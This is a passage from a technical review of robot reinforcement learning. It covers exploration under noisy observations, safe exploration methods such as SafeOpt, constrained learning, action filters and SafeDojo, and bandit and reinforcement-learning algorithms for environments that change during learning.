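Hou and colleagues call their method *learning-progress monitoring*. It uses two versions of the world model, one from before its latest update and one from after:

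r = g(o, a) − ε

Here ε is the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error on a new reading. A second network, g, estimates the logarithm of the error that the previous version made in the same situation. Both errors come from readings that the model had not yet trained on, so the false progress in the shortcut disappears and the lamp gives no reward on average. The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement, so cutting an error from 0.1 to 0.09 earns the same reward as cutting it from 1 to 0.9.

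Learning-progress monitoring needs one extra network, which takes much less computation than several world models. But in the valley test without the noise-producing action, it visited 77 percent of the possible situations, and four of the six other methods visited more. The group of disagreeing models visited 91 percent. With the noisy action, learning-progress monitoring came first with 67 percent, and the disagreeing models came second with 61 percent. That lead is uncertain because the test had only five runs per method and the results varied widely. It is clearer that noise reduced its coverage less, by 12 percent compared with 33 percent for the disagreeing models.

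In a simulated maze with 2,176 possible positions, the method visited 1,434 when one wall displayed random pixels and, based on the reported averages, only about 1,269 without the noise. Noise should not help a learner explore, so the difference of 165 positions probably reflects chance or some detail of the setup. This difference is larger than the method's average lead of 95 positions over the second-best method.

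A changing world could cause another problem. If a new lamp makes a familiar room look different, the current model's error jumps while g still predicts the old, smaller error. The formula then gives a negative reward, which discourages the robot from visiting the room just when its model needs new data. The critic method instead gives a large bonus immediately, because the error exceeds the old estimate. Neither paper tests such a change.

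### Exploring towards a goal

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a learner that does not measure noise. It represents each state s by a vector ψ(s) and moves towards states whose vectors resemble that of a given goal g. In effect, its reward is the similarity ψ(s)·ψ(g). At first, almost every state's vector resembles the goal's. When the learner visits a region without finding the goal, training makes that region's vectors less similar to the goal's, so the learner explores elsewhere.

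In a simulated maze of four rooms, one room added a random number to every observation. The RND learner spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as the goal-directed learner did. The comparison doesn't show how much of that difference the noise caused, because the two learners explore differently even without it. Noise had a modest effect on the task, lowering the RND learner's success rate by about 11 percent from 90 percent and the goal-directed learner's by about 8 percent from 98 percent.

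The goal-directed method requires someone to specify the goal state in advance. If the goal is unreachable, the learner eventually moves at random. Bastankhah and colleagues examined the method on mazes and on a block-moving task with a simulated robot arm.

None of these three recent studies reports a trial on a physical robot, where surprising events include collisions and dropped objects. Hou and colleagues tested one comparable hazard, a simulated maze with lava squares that end the attempt. Too much curiosity can drive a learner into the lava. In this maze, learning-progress monitoring did about as well as Pathak's older method.

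## Exploring without damaging the robot, from 2005

The curious learners explored in simulation, where collisions do no damage. On a real robot, every exploratory command loads the motors and gears. When Leo, a walking robot at Delft University of Technology, learned without first observing a preprogrammed controller, its commands were so large and changed so rapidly that its gearboxes could withstand only about five minutes of learning.

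### Gear wear and falls

*Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) compared nine ways of choosing actions on a simulation of the robot Leo, to avoid damaging the real one. The simulated Leo learned with SARSA and chose among seven voltages for each joint about 30 times a second.

Gears wear when the torque changes direction, because the teeth lose contact and then meet again on the other side. For each reversal, the researchers calculated the number N of such load cycles that the gear could survive, and added 1/(45N) to a running total, since the gear has 45 teeth. A total of 1 predicts a failure, so the final total is roughly the number of gears the robot would wear out. Eight of the nine methods gave these averages over 50 runs:

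| How the robot chose its commands | Gears worn out | Falls | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest-rated | 69 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| One in twenty at random | 79 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| One in twenty at random, but close to the previous command | 55 | 2,478 | 2,193 |
| Correlated noise on one command in twenty | 63 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| Correlated noise on every command | 58 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
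| Every command within one voltage level of the last | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| Every command within two levels of the last | 4.9 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| Within one level, plus correlated noise | 2.9 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

The correlated noise comes from the *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, which keeps most of its previous value at each step:

n ← (1 − θ)n + σg

Here g is a fresh Gaussian random number. *Correlated Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hensel, 2019) explains that θ = 1 gives independent noise and θ = 0 gives a random walk. The Delft simulation used θ = 0.001, which is close to a random walk. The noise changed a command by only about 0.2 volts per step, but each change took about half a minute to fade, and the noise could build up to a typical size of 4.8 volts out of a maximum of 10.7. A steady push of that size causes few extra gear reversals but easily unbalances a walking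 robot, which probably explains why the robot fell every two seconds with this method even though its gear wear was ordinary.

It also earned by far the highest reward. The resulting gait had high steps, and the swinging foot moved at 0.87 metres per second just before it landed, compared with 0.66 after learning with random actions. The fatigue figures do not include damage from these impacts.

Random actions caused little of the gear wear. A robot that always chose the highest-rated command wore out 69 gears, compared with 79 when it also took random actions, and this difference is well within the variation between runs. Most of the wear came from the learned policy, which kept reversing the voltage. Restricting only the exploratory commands therefore helped little, but restricting every command to within one level of the previous one reduced the wear to 1.9 gears.

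When the voltage can change by only one level per step, the robot Leo needs six steps, or 0.2 seconds, to go from full voltage in one direction to full voltage in the other. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that this is too slow to prevent some falls. Allowing two levels per step halved the time, and falls dropped from 5,099 to 2,962, but gear wear rose to 4.9. No method did best on both falls and gear wear, so the choice depends on which part of the robot breaks first. Leo's weak point was its aluminium gears, and steel gears would tolerate more reversals.

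### Noise that a motor can follow

Most deep reinforcement learning methods for continuous commands add independent Gaussian noise at every step. A motor follows such noise poorly because it takes time to respond. Suppose that at each step a joint moves a tenth of the way towards the commanded position. If the noise in the commands has a standard deviation of 1, the joint's position varies with a standard deviation of only 0.23, because successive noise values largely cancel. Adding a constant offset of 1 to the commands would eventually move the joint by 1.

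When commands are sent ten times as often, the joint moves about a hundredth of the way to the commanded position per step, and the deviation falls to 0.07. The motor still receives every jolt, so the robot wears faster even though it explores less.

Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, revived a method from 2008 called *state-dependent exploration*. The command is

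a = μ(s) + ε(s; θ_ε)

where μ is the policy and ε is a function with randomly drawn parameters θ_ε. In the simplest version, ε is θ_ε times the state. If θ_ε is 0.5, a joint that leans by 0.1 always receives an extra 0.05, and the extra command changes only as fast as the joint moves. The robot is in effect trying out a slightly different policy. The original method drew new parameters once per attempt, which gives too little variety in long attempts. Raffin and colleagues drew them every n steps and calculated the noise from the policy network's internal features instead of the raw state.

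On a simulated hopping robot, independent noise changed the command by about 19 percent of its full range per step and gave an average score of 2,434. State-dependent noise with n = 8 changed it by 15 percent and averaged 2,646, but the difference in scores could be due to chance. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise was smoother than both but scored lower, at 2,200. The high reward for Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise in the Delft simulation therefore depended on the task and settings.

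The difference was clearer on hardware. Raffin and colleagues tried independent noise on a humanoid's flexible neck, which four tendons pull into position, and had to stop early because the rapid changes were damaging the tendons. With state-dependent noise, the neck could train for two hours. The resulting controller had an average position error of 2.7 mm and about half the jitter of one trained with independent noise passed through a smoothing filter. An existing controller based on a model of the neck was at least as accurate and slightly smoother. A four-legged robot using the same exploration method learned to walk in about eight hours of practice.

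### Exploiting a demonstration

Smooth noise can still drive a robot off a table. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed safe exploration among five practical research problems. In their example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers often hand-code rules against such actions, which works if only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them in advance.

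An earlier proposal was to avoid deliberate exploration altogether. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) considered learning methods that deliberately steer a machine into poorly understood situations. A helicopter that does this may crash. They proved that if a teacher first demonstrates the task, the learner can come close to the teacher's performance just by repeatedly trying the policy it believes to be best. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* summarises the procedure:

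1. Record a human controlling the machine.
2. Fit a model of the machine to the data.
3. Find the best policy according to the model.
4. Try the policy. Stop if it works well. Otherwise add the new data and return to step 2.

With enough recordings of the teacher's demonstrations, the model predicts the teacher's results accurately. The model's best policy must therefore have a predicted result at least as good as the teacher's. If the real result matches the prediction, the robot has done about as well as the teacher. If it is much worse, the robot has reached a situation where the model was wrong, and the new data correct it. The model can be wrong in only a limited number of ways, so the failures eventually stop. The bound on the number of failures grows polynomially with the number of states for machines with finitely many states, and with the dimension of the state for machines with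 linear dynamics.

Suppose a teacher demonstrates the side grasp, which succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the model wrongly predicts 90 percent for a third grasp, the robot tries it, fails repeatedly and corrects the model. But if the model wrongly predicts 40 percent for the rim pinch, which succeeds 80 percent of the time, the robot never tries it and the error remains. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the robot will match the teacher's performance.

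The guarantee also limits how many policies fail, but not how badly. A helicopter could crash on the first policy that relies on an error in the model. The proof also assumes that the machine's dynamics stay the same. If a rotor blade wears after the demonstration, the pooled data mix flights with different dynamics. Many recent systems also start from human demonstrations and explore only near a pretrained policy, often with a person ready to intervene.

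### SafeOpt and the pessimistic estimate

*SafeOpt*, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, deliberately explores, but only where the evidence already suggests that it is safe. The engineer provides one safe setting and a minimum acceptable score. The method then assumes that similar settings have similar scores, and permits a new setting only if

estimated score − β × standard deviation ≥ minimum score

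UCB1 tries an option because it might be good. SafeOpt requires in addition that the setting be acceptable even on a pessimistic estimate.

Suppose a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, has a controller gain of 5. A test flight scores 10, and a score below 4 is dangerous. The measurement noise has variance 1, and the variance of the difference in true score between two gains grows by 4 for each unit of distance between them. (SafeOpt usually assumes smoother curves, but follows the same rule.) At a distance d from the tested gain, the estimate is 10 with variance 1 + 4d. With β = 2, a gain is permitted if

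10 − 2√(1 + 4d) ≥ 4

which gives d ≤ 2. The quadrotor may therefore try gains from 3 to 7.

Among the permitted settings, SafeOpt considers those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the permitted range, and it picks the most uncertain one. Here that is either end of the range, so suppose it tries a gain of 7. If the flight scores 11, the Kalman formula gives a learning rate of 9/10, a new estimate of 10.9 and a variance of 0.9, and the permitted range then extends to a gain of about 9.75. If the flight scores 5 instead, the estimate falls to 5.5 and its pessimistic value is 3.6, so the quadrotor must not use a gain of 7 again.

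In 2016, Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor. They started from a safe controller that performed poorly and reported that SafeOpt improved it quickly and safely without human intervention.

### When the certificate is wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee holds with high probability if the assumptions about the noise and the shape of the curve are correct. In the example, a gain of 7 has a 2.3 percent chance of being dangerous before the quadrotor tries it. (The theory uses a larger β, so that the guarantee covers all trials together.)

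If the real noise variance is 9 but the program assumes 1, the variance at a gain of 7 is 9 + 8 = 17, and the chance of danger is 7.3 percent. Over twenty independent trials, the chance of at least one dangerous trial is 78 percent, compared with 37 percent at the risk the program calculates. With the right noise variance, the program would have permitted only the original gain of 5. It would have needed nine flights at that gain, still averaging 10, to justify trying a gain of 7.

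If a systematic sensing error makes every score 7 points too high, the original setting is already dangerous, and repeated flights will not reveal the error.

A change in the machine can be worse. Suppose the quadrotor has flown 20 times at one gain with an average score of 10, then a damaged propeller lowers the true score to 3. A program that averages all its data, using the correct noise variance of 1, would need about 100 more flights at the new score before it stopped allowing that gain. If a score of 3 usually means a crash, the quadrotor will not survive that many flights.

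A program can allow for drift by increasing the variance of each estimate over time, as the Kalman filter does. If the variance grows by 0.5 per flight, a gain with a score of 10 and a variance of 1 no longer counts as safe after 16 flights without a new test. The quadrotor then has to keep retesting safe settings to continue using them, much as an adaptive controller needs persistent excitation. This protects against slow wear, but not against sudden damage such as a propeller breaking between two flights.

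### Limits on cost and on single actions

SafeOpt suits a few adjustable numbers, but a neural network may have billions. *Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the robot a cost as well as a reward, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays below a budget d. Most versions combine the two as

reward − η × cost

and adjust η during training:

η ← max(0, η + α(average cost − d))

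The penalty grows while the robot exceeds the budget and shrinks while the robot is under it. With a fixed penalty, the engineer would have to guess how many successes one collision is worth.

The constraint applies to an average. If each collision counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01 per attempt, a policy that destroys the gripper once in a hundred attempts satisfies the constraint. The robot also has to collide, or learn from recorded collisions, to find out which actions cause them.

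An *action filter* instead checks every command and overrides the dangerous ones. One common type uses a *control barrier function*, a measure of the distance from danger that the filter keeps from shrinking too quickly. Suppose a filter lets a gripper move at most a fifth of the remaining distance to a wall in each step. If the gripper is 10 cm away and is commanded to move 5 cm closer, the filter reduces the move to 2 cm. The next move can be at most 1.6 cm, and so on, so the gripper can keep getting closer but never reaches the wall.

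This guarantee depends on the measured distance. If the camera places the wall 1 cm too far away, the filter still allows the eleventh step, and the gripper hits the wall. A delay between measurement and movement causes a similar error.

The filter can also mislead the learner. If the robot records its original 5 cm command with the harmless result of the 2 cm move, it learns that commanding 5 cm is safe. This holds only while the filter is on, so relying on that estimate becomes dangerous once an engineer removes the filter.

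### Practising in a learned simulator

*SafeDojo* (2026) moves exploration into a world model that generates video of what would happen after a sequence of actions. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. For each starting image, the policy generates 16 attempts, and the world model predicts the resulting frames eight steps at a time. One network classifies from the frames whether the task succeeded, and another estimates the probability of a collision at each step. Each attempt's risk score is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities.

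The method measures each attempt's reward and cost in standard deviations from the group's average, then subtracts η times the cost from the reward. If an attempt's reward is one standard deviation above average and its cost is two above, η = 0.2 gives a score of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so training makes the attempt more likely. With η = 0.6, the score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and training makes it less likely.

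The tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an obstacle stands near the robot's target. In the table, a safe success is a task completed without a collision. The last column averages the paper's results for the 16 tasks.

| Method | Success | Safe success | Attempts without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of collision-free demonstrations | 52% | 39% | 64% |
| The same policy with an action filter | 32% | 29% | 82% |
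| Constrained learning without a world model | 54% | 45% | 71% |
| World model without a safety cost | 61% | 45% | 64% |
| SafeDojo | 65% | 53% | 73% |

The action filter prevented the most collisions, but it also stopped the robot from completing many tasks. SafeDojo outperformed ordinary constrained learning mainly by completing more tasks, since their collision rates were almost the same. When the researchers moved the obstacle to a position along the robot's path that was not used in training, both methods had a safe success rate of about 50 percent.

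SafeDojo safely completed 35 of 50 attempts across five tasks on real Franka arms, compared with 18 for constrained learning and 8 for the action filter. Each method had only ten attempts per task, so the results for single tasks are uncertain, but the overall difference is large.

The robot avoided dangerous practice because the collisions used for training happened in a physics simulator. For each group of four tasks, the researchers trained the world model and its judges on 1,500 simulated attempts, half of them with collisions. They then adapted the system to the real robot with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

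The policies also collided in 27 percent of the simulated tests, although their average predicted cost at the selected stage of training was 0.101, well below the safety budget of 0.2. The paper notes that meeting the budget in imagined attempts does not show that the robot will meet it in use. Training favours attempts that appear safe, including those whose collisions the network has missed, much as Q-learning favours actions with overestimated values.

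The safe success rate also depended on the starting value of η. On one task, it was 38 percent when η started at 0.1, 58 percent at 0.2 and 26 percent at 0.6. Training made only 20 to 100 updates, each of which changed η slightly, so it could not fully correct a poor starting value.

### Successes that are unsafe

A robot that avoids the designated obstacle can also crush or spill something else. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked simulated attempts by 24 vision-language-action models for eight kinds of violation, including exerting a contact force above 200 newtons, moving an unrelated object by more than 5 mm, and tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees. They applied each limit only where the task allowed the robot to respect it, so a robot could tilt a bottle to place it in a wine rack.

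On the LIBERO tabletop tasks, fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90 percent of attempts, but each committed a safety violation in 18 to 28 percent. In RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, between 38 and 56 percent of each policy's successes included a violation. Policies that succeeded more often there were not safer. In one group tested on the same starting conditions, the success rate ranged from 43 to 82 percent, while the share of safe attempts stayed between 49 and 52 percent.

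A reward based only on success does not penalize these violations. Of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO, the two trained with reinforcement learning ranked tenth and fifteenth for safety.

Some violations may reflect the task or the chosen limit. In one kitchen task, every policy broke a limit each time it successfully moved an object from a drawer to a counter. The 200-newton limit is adapted from a standard for robots that work near people, and simulated contact forces are only approximate. Halving or doubling the limits changed the absolute rates, though moderate changes mostly preserved the policies' ranking.

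Excessive forces on LIBERO typically lasted a single control step, so a filter that responds only after the force rises would usually act too late. Training can discourage the approach that leads to the impact. Fan and colleagues took 607 pairs of successful attempts by one policy. Both attempts in a pair had the same starting position, but only one was safe, and the policy was trained to prefer it. The share of safe attempts rose from 85 to 91 percent on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. In a small trial on a physical SO-101 arm, they found safety violations in 4 of 26 successful attempts.

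## Algorithms for a world that changes during learning, from 2008

A robot that averages over all its past experience adapts slowly to a change, as the quadrotor program did after a propeller broke. It adapts more slowly the longer it has been learning.

Suppose the rim pinch has succeeded in 80 percent of 1,000 trials. The finger pads then wear smooth, and the pinch now succeeds only 20 percent of the time. After n more trials, its average is about

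(800 + 0.2n) / (1,000 + n)

This estimate takes about 1,000 more trials to fall below 0.5, or nearly 17 hours at a minute per trial. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the expected estimate after n more trials is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.5 after 7 trials.

If the side grasp succeeds 60 percent of the time, the robot should switch to it once the estimate for the pinch drops below 0.6. That takes about 500 trials with the plain average and 4 with the constant rate. Until it switches, the robot loses 0.4 successes per trial on average, for a total of about 200 with the plain average and fewer than 2 with the constant rate.

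A constant rate leaves an error that never goes away. The variance of this error is 0.1/1.9, or about 5 percent, of the noise variance. For a grasp that succeeds 80 percent of the time, the estimate is typically off by 0.09, compared with 0.013 for an average of 1,000 trials.

A constant learning rate isn't enough in the opposite case, when a bad option has become good. Suppose the pinch succeeded in only 20 of 100 trials, so the robot settled on the side grasp. An engineer then fits new finger pads that would make the pinch work 90 percent of the time. If the side grasp works as well as before, the robot keeps using it and never updates its estimate of the pinch. If the robot instead tries the pinch once in every twenty attempts, a learning rate of 0.1 brings the estimate above 0.6 after nine pinches, which takes about three hours. The plain average needs 134 pinches, or almost two days.

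Rules that explore efficiently in a stationary world are badly suited to a changing one. After 100,000 attempts, a rule that achieves the Lai–Robbins minimum for success rates of 0.6 and 0.8 tries the worse grasp only about once in 10,000 attempts, or about once a week at a minute per attempt. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that any rule with logarithmic regret in a stationary world can have a regret of at least order T/ln T over T attempts if the world changes, so its average loss per attempt can shrink very slowly.

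### Forgetting on purpose

One remedy is to make old trials count for less in UCB. *Discounted UCB*, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, multiplies the weight of every past result by a number slightly below 1 at each attempt. With a factor of 0.99, a result loses about 63 percent of its weight in 100 attempts. While a grasp goes unused, its average stays the same because all its results lose weight equally, but its effective number of trials shrinks. Its exploration bonus therefore grows until the robot tries it again.

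Garivier and Moulines introduced *sliding-window UCB*, which ignores everything before the last τ attempts. For rewards between 0 and 1, the score of an option that the robot has used n times within the window is

mean within the window + √(ξ ln τ / n)

where ξ is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that ξ is 0.6 and one grasp is worse than the other by 0.2. By a rough calculation, a window of 1,000 attempts makes the robot use the worse grasp about 58 times per thousand attempts, for a loss of 12 successes. A window of 100 raises this to about 190 times and 37 successes, but the last misleading result disappears after 100 minutes instead of 17 hours.

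Garivier and Moulines proved that, when the number N of abrupt changes is known, both methods have a regret close to √T over T attempts, the lowest order possible for any method. Ignoring constant factors, the best memory for discounted UCB is √(T/N) attempts. With ten changes in 100,000 attempts, this is only 100 attempts, although the world changes only once every 10,000 attempts on average.

The constants are large, however. For two grasps that differ by 0.2, the bound for discounted UCB allows about three million wrong choices in those 100,000 attempts, so it's useful only for describing long-run growth. But in the original experiments, according to *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), the sliding window did slightly better than discounting, and both did much better than ordinary UCB1. *Agent57* (2020) describes an Atari-playing program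 that uses a simplified sliding-window rule with occasional random choices.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

In a changing world, regret depends on what the robot is compared with. Suppose the pinch succeeds 80 percent of the time and the side grasp 20 percent, and the rates swap halfway through the run. Always using the same grasp succeeds 50 percent of the time overall, and so does choosing at random. A robot that chooses at random therefore has no regret compared with the best single grasp, although it could have succeeded 80 percent of the time by starting with the pinch and switching halfway. *Dynamic regret* compares the robot with the best option at each moment, so this robot's dynamic regret averages 0.3 successes per attempt.

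In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) related the lowest possible dynamic regret to the amount of change. They measured change by taking the largest change in any option's expected reward at each attempt and adding these up over the whole run. The *variation budget* V is an upper limit on this total. A sudden fall in success rate from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 0.6 to the total, and so does gradual wear that lowers the rate by 0.0006 in each of 1,000 attempts.

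With K options, the lowest worst-case regret is of the order

(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

The exponents come from the hardest case that the budget permits. Divide the run into blocks of B attempts. In each block, one randomly chosen option has a success rate of 0.5 + ε and the others have 0.5. If ε is about 1/√B, the robot can't reliably identify the better option before the block ends, so it loses about √B successes per block, or T/√B in total. The changes between blocks use about T/B^(3/2) of the budget. Setting this equal to the full budget V gives B = (T/V)^(2/3) and a regret of V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

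For V = 1 and 100,000 attempts, the regret is about 2,150, ignoring constants and the number of options. The corresponding worst case in a stationary world is √T, or about 320. If wear continues at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T and the average loss per attempt never reaches zero. Cutting the rate of change a thousandfold then lowers that loss only tenfold.

Besbes and colleagues come close to this rate by restarting the learner on a schedule calculated from the budget V, so an engineer has to know V in advance. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) avoids this by using a second bandit algorithm to choose the window length. In a simulation with an unknown budget, this method had much less regret than sliding-window UCB.

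### Several actions in a row

When a task takes several actions, both the rewards and the results of the actions can change. If the mug becomes harder to nudge away from the wall, nudging loses value even though the final grasp works as well as before. Researchers therefore use one variation budget for rewards and another for the probabilities of moving between states. Dynamic regret is the sum, over all attempts, of the difference between the value of the best policy for that attempt and the value of the policy the robot used.

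Sliding windows and scheduled restarts also work for these problems. Weichao Mao and colleagues developed *RestartQ-UCB*, a form of Q-learning that resets its table at fixed intervals. Each reset sets every entry to the highest total reward still possible, so the robot has to try an action before ruling it out. For a task with five states, five actions, five steps per attempt, 10,000 attempts and a total budget of 10, the formula for scheduling restarts gives 20 learning periods of 500 attempts each.

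The engineer again has to know the budget. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, set out to remove this requirement for a wide range of learning algorithms. They claimed a regret of the order of the smaller of

√(LT) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3)

where L is the number of changes. The first expression suits a few large jumps, and the second suits many small ones. Their method, called MASTER, runs copies of a learner for stationary worlds, with different lengths and random starting times. It restarts learning if the rewards violate the limit on regret that the learner should satisfy in a stationary world.

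*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) raises two objections. The first is that MASTER's tests are so cautious that, even in the simplest tabular problems tried, the tests couldn't raise an alarm before about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ attempts. That many attempts would take 27 trillion years at a minute each, and more than 440,000 years in a simulator running a million per second.

Their second objection concerns the proof. MASTER randomly schedules the start of each copy in advance. The proof calculates the probability that a copy starts at a given time, given that no alarm has yet ended the current block. But whether an alarm has occurred depends on which copies have already started, so this condition changes the probability. Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that the published bound is invalid and say they know of no way to repair it. This leaves the bound unproved but doesn't show that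 it's false. They also developed competing methods, so an independent check would be valuable.

### Detecting a change

Their alternative is to look for changes directly in the results of each action. One of their detectors, the *generalised likelihood ratio test*, considers every way to split a history of n results into an earlier and a later part. For a split after result k, it calculates

k × KL(earlier mean, overall mean) + (n − k) × KL(later mean, overall mean)

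Here KL is the same divergence as in the Lai–Robbins bound. The total is large if two separate success rates explain the results much better than a single one does. The detector raises an alarm if any split exceeds the threshold

ln(n^(3/2) / δ)

where δ sets the tolerance for false alarms.

Suppose the robot has tried the pinch 100 times with an 80 percent success rate, and the rate then falls to 20 percent. With δ = 0.0045, the setting for a run of 50,000 attempts, the detector needs about 19 more pinches to detect the change if the results match these rates. Dividing δ by 100 makes false alarms rarer but raises the delay to about 29 pinches. The robot uses an outdated policy during the delay, but after a false alarm it discards good estimates and has to relearn them.

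Small changes are much harder to detect. If the rate falls only to 60 percent, a detector with 100 earlier results will probably never raise an alarm, however many new results arrive. With 1,000 earlier results, it needs about 190 new ones. The guarantees therefore require a minimum size of change and enough time between changes.

### Probing actions that look inferior

A detector can only use results that the robot collects. A good learner soon avoids the worse grasp, so if the learner alone chooses which grasps to try, the detector could easily miss an improvement in that grasp. The robot has to keep testing actions that appear worse, for the same reason that adaptive controllers need persistent excitation.

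The best probing rate balances the loss from probes against the loss from detecting changes late. If a fraction α of T attempts are probes, their total loss is proportional to αT. If the detector needs n probes after each of N changes, detection delays add up to nN/α attempts. If each probe and each delayed attempt loses the same amount, the best fraction is √(nN/T). For n = 19, N = 9 and T = 50,000, this is about one attempt in 17. The total loss is then proportional to √(nNT), which explains the √(NT) in the regret bounds. Since the robot doesn't know N in advance, DARLING and the same group's method for bandits probe rarely at first and more often after each restart.

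DARLING adds a detector to any suitable learner for a stationary world. At fixed intervals, the detector takes over for a whole attempt and chooses every action at random. It uses these results only to detect changes. For each combination of state, action and step, one test checks the rewards and others check how often each next state follows. When a test signals a change, DARLING erases the learner's estimates and all the detection histories.

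With S states, A actions and H steps per attempt, DARLING's regret is on the order of √(SAH³NT), up to logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. DARLING's regret bound assumes that changes are far enough apart and that random actions reach every state with at least a fixed probability. The second condition holds in any small, well-connected problem, but the required number of attempts becomes very large if random actions rarely reach some state, as in the earlier task that needed ten correct choices in a row.

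DARLING earned the most reward in every test with abrupt changes and also did well under drift. The tests used ten simulated problems, with 50,000 attempts each and as many as 659 changes on average. Almost all the experiments broke the theory's assumptions.

It's unclear how much of this success came from detecting changes. With the published probing formula and natural logarithms, a problem with five states, five actions and five steps gets one probing attempt in about 4,700, or 11 in the whole run. The detector needs at least 14 results for the same action before it can raise an alarm, even if they switch from all failures to all successes, so DARLING would never restart in a problem this small. Larger problems get more probes but also have more histories to fill, so much of DARLING's lead may come from its underlying learner, which differs from the one in RestartQ-UCB.

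The same group first described DAL, its method for bandits, in 2025. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) applied it to many kinds of bandit. DAL doesn't have to probe every action if the actions are related. For example, if the expected reward is a weighted sum of ten known features with unknown weights, ten suitably chosen actions are enough to reveal any change in the weights.

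The forced probes are again rare. For two grasps and 50,000 attempts, the formula schedules the second round of probes after about 74,000 attempts, so a run without a restart ends before that round. In experiments with a limited set of actions, the researchers also gave the detector the results of the learner's own choices, which often revealed a change before the next forced probe. DAL had the lowest regret or close to it in most of the simulations and on nine real datasets, which included stock prices, advertising clicks and sensor measurements but no robot data.

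A separate experiment shows more clearly what forced probes can do, because the detectors received data only from those probes. Over 50,000 attempts with an average of 9.3 changes, probing the actions in a fixed order detected 5.1 changes, after an average delay of 1,624 attempts. At a minute per attempt, that delay is 27 hours. A second bandit algorithm, which probed actions more often when they showed signs of change, detected 6.3 changes and cut the delay to 1,030 attempts. Its regret was about the same over 50,000 attempts, but 13 percent lower over a million.

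Restarts suit slow drift better than fast drift. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared DAL with a method that gives recent data more weight and was given the true amount of variation. At the slowest drift in two of three simulated problems, the weighting method had 3.4 and 7.3 times as much regret as DAL. At faster drift, it had less regret than DAL in two of the three. A slowly changing world looks stationary for long enough for DAL to learn from it, and DAL can restart once the changes add up. Fast drift makes DAL's estimates useless before its detector has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

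### Restarts that keep some of the past

A full restart erases estimates that may still be correct. If only the nudge has changed, the robot doesn't need to relearn how to grasp a free-standing mug. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) tried three changes to RestartQ-UCB's scheduled full restarts.

In a *partial restart*, the program raises each action's estimated value only by the most that its true value can change under the variation budgets. This limit is the reward budget plus half the product of the transition budget and the highest value at later steps. If the reward budget is 0.5, the transition budget is 0.4 and the highest later value is 1.5, the limit is 0.8. An estimate of 1.2 then restarts at 2.0, while a full restart in a five-step task could raise it to 5. With a partial restart, the robot therefore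 needs fewer trials to rule out poor actions.

With an *adaptive restart*, the robot starts learning again only if this is likely to earn more than continuing would by the end of the run. Suppose the robot earned 30 points during its first learning period, later earned as many as 100 in a period of the same length, and now earns 60. With ten periods left, continuing should earn 600 points, while restarting should earn 30 + 9 × 100 = 930. With one period left, the robot should continue, because 60 is more than 30. This rule can't detect that an unused action has improved, because the robot's current reward doesn't fall.

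A *selective restart* changes only the estimates along the path to one state and action. When the robot takes that action in that state again, the program adds the reward to the estimated value of the next state and compares the sum with the sum from the previous visit. If the sums differ by less than the limit used in partial restarts, the program moves the estimates along the path in the direction of the difference. The researchers combined this method with a different learning algorithm, RandomizedQ.

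They tested the methods on a small random problem and on a simulated combination lock that gives few rewards and is hard to explore. Partial and adaptive restarts together cut dynamic regret by 74 percent on the random problem and by 45 percent on the lock with abrupt changes, compared with RestartQ-UCB. Selective restarts cut it by 91 percent on the same lock, but this version also used a different learner, so the reduction doesn't measure the effect of selective restarts alone.

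Each test had only five runs. Partial restarts require the budgets in advance, and Nonaka and colleagues expect them to resemble full restarts if the engineer has to guess generously. Selective restarts worked almost perfectly at first but began to lose reward after several thousand attempts, and their update formula has no proof.

### From small tables to robots

Most of these guarantees apply to a small number of separate states and actions, or to rewards with a simple known structure. A robot with a camera rarely sees the same image twice, so it can't keep a separate history for every situation. DAL can monitor continuous actions by probing points on a grid, but a grid with ten settings for each of seven joints has ten million points, and probing each point once would take 19 years at a minute per probe. The theory also assumes that changes don't depend on the robot's actions, but a gripper's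 finger pads wear out with use.

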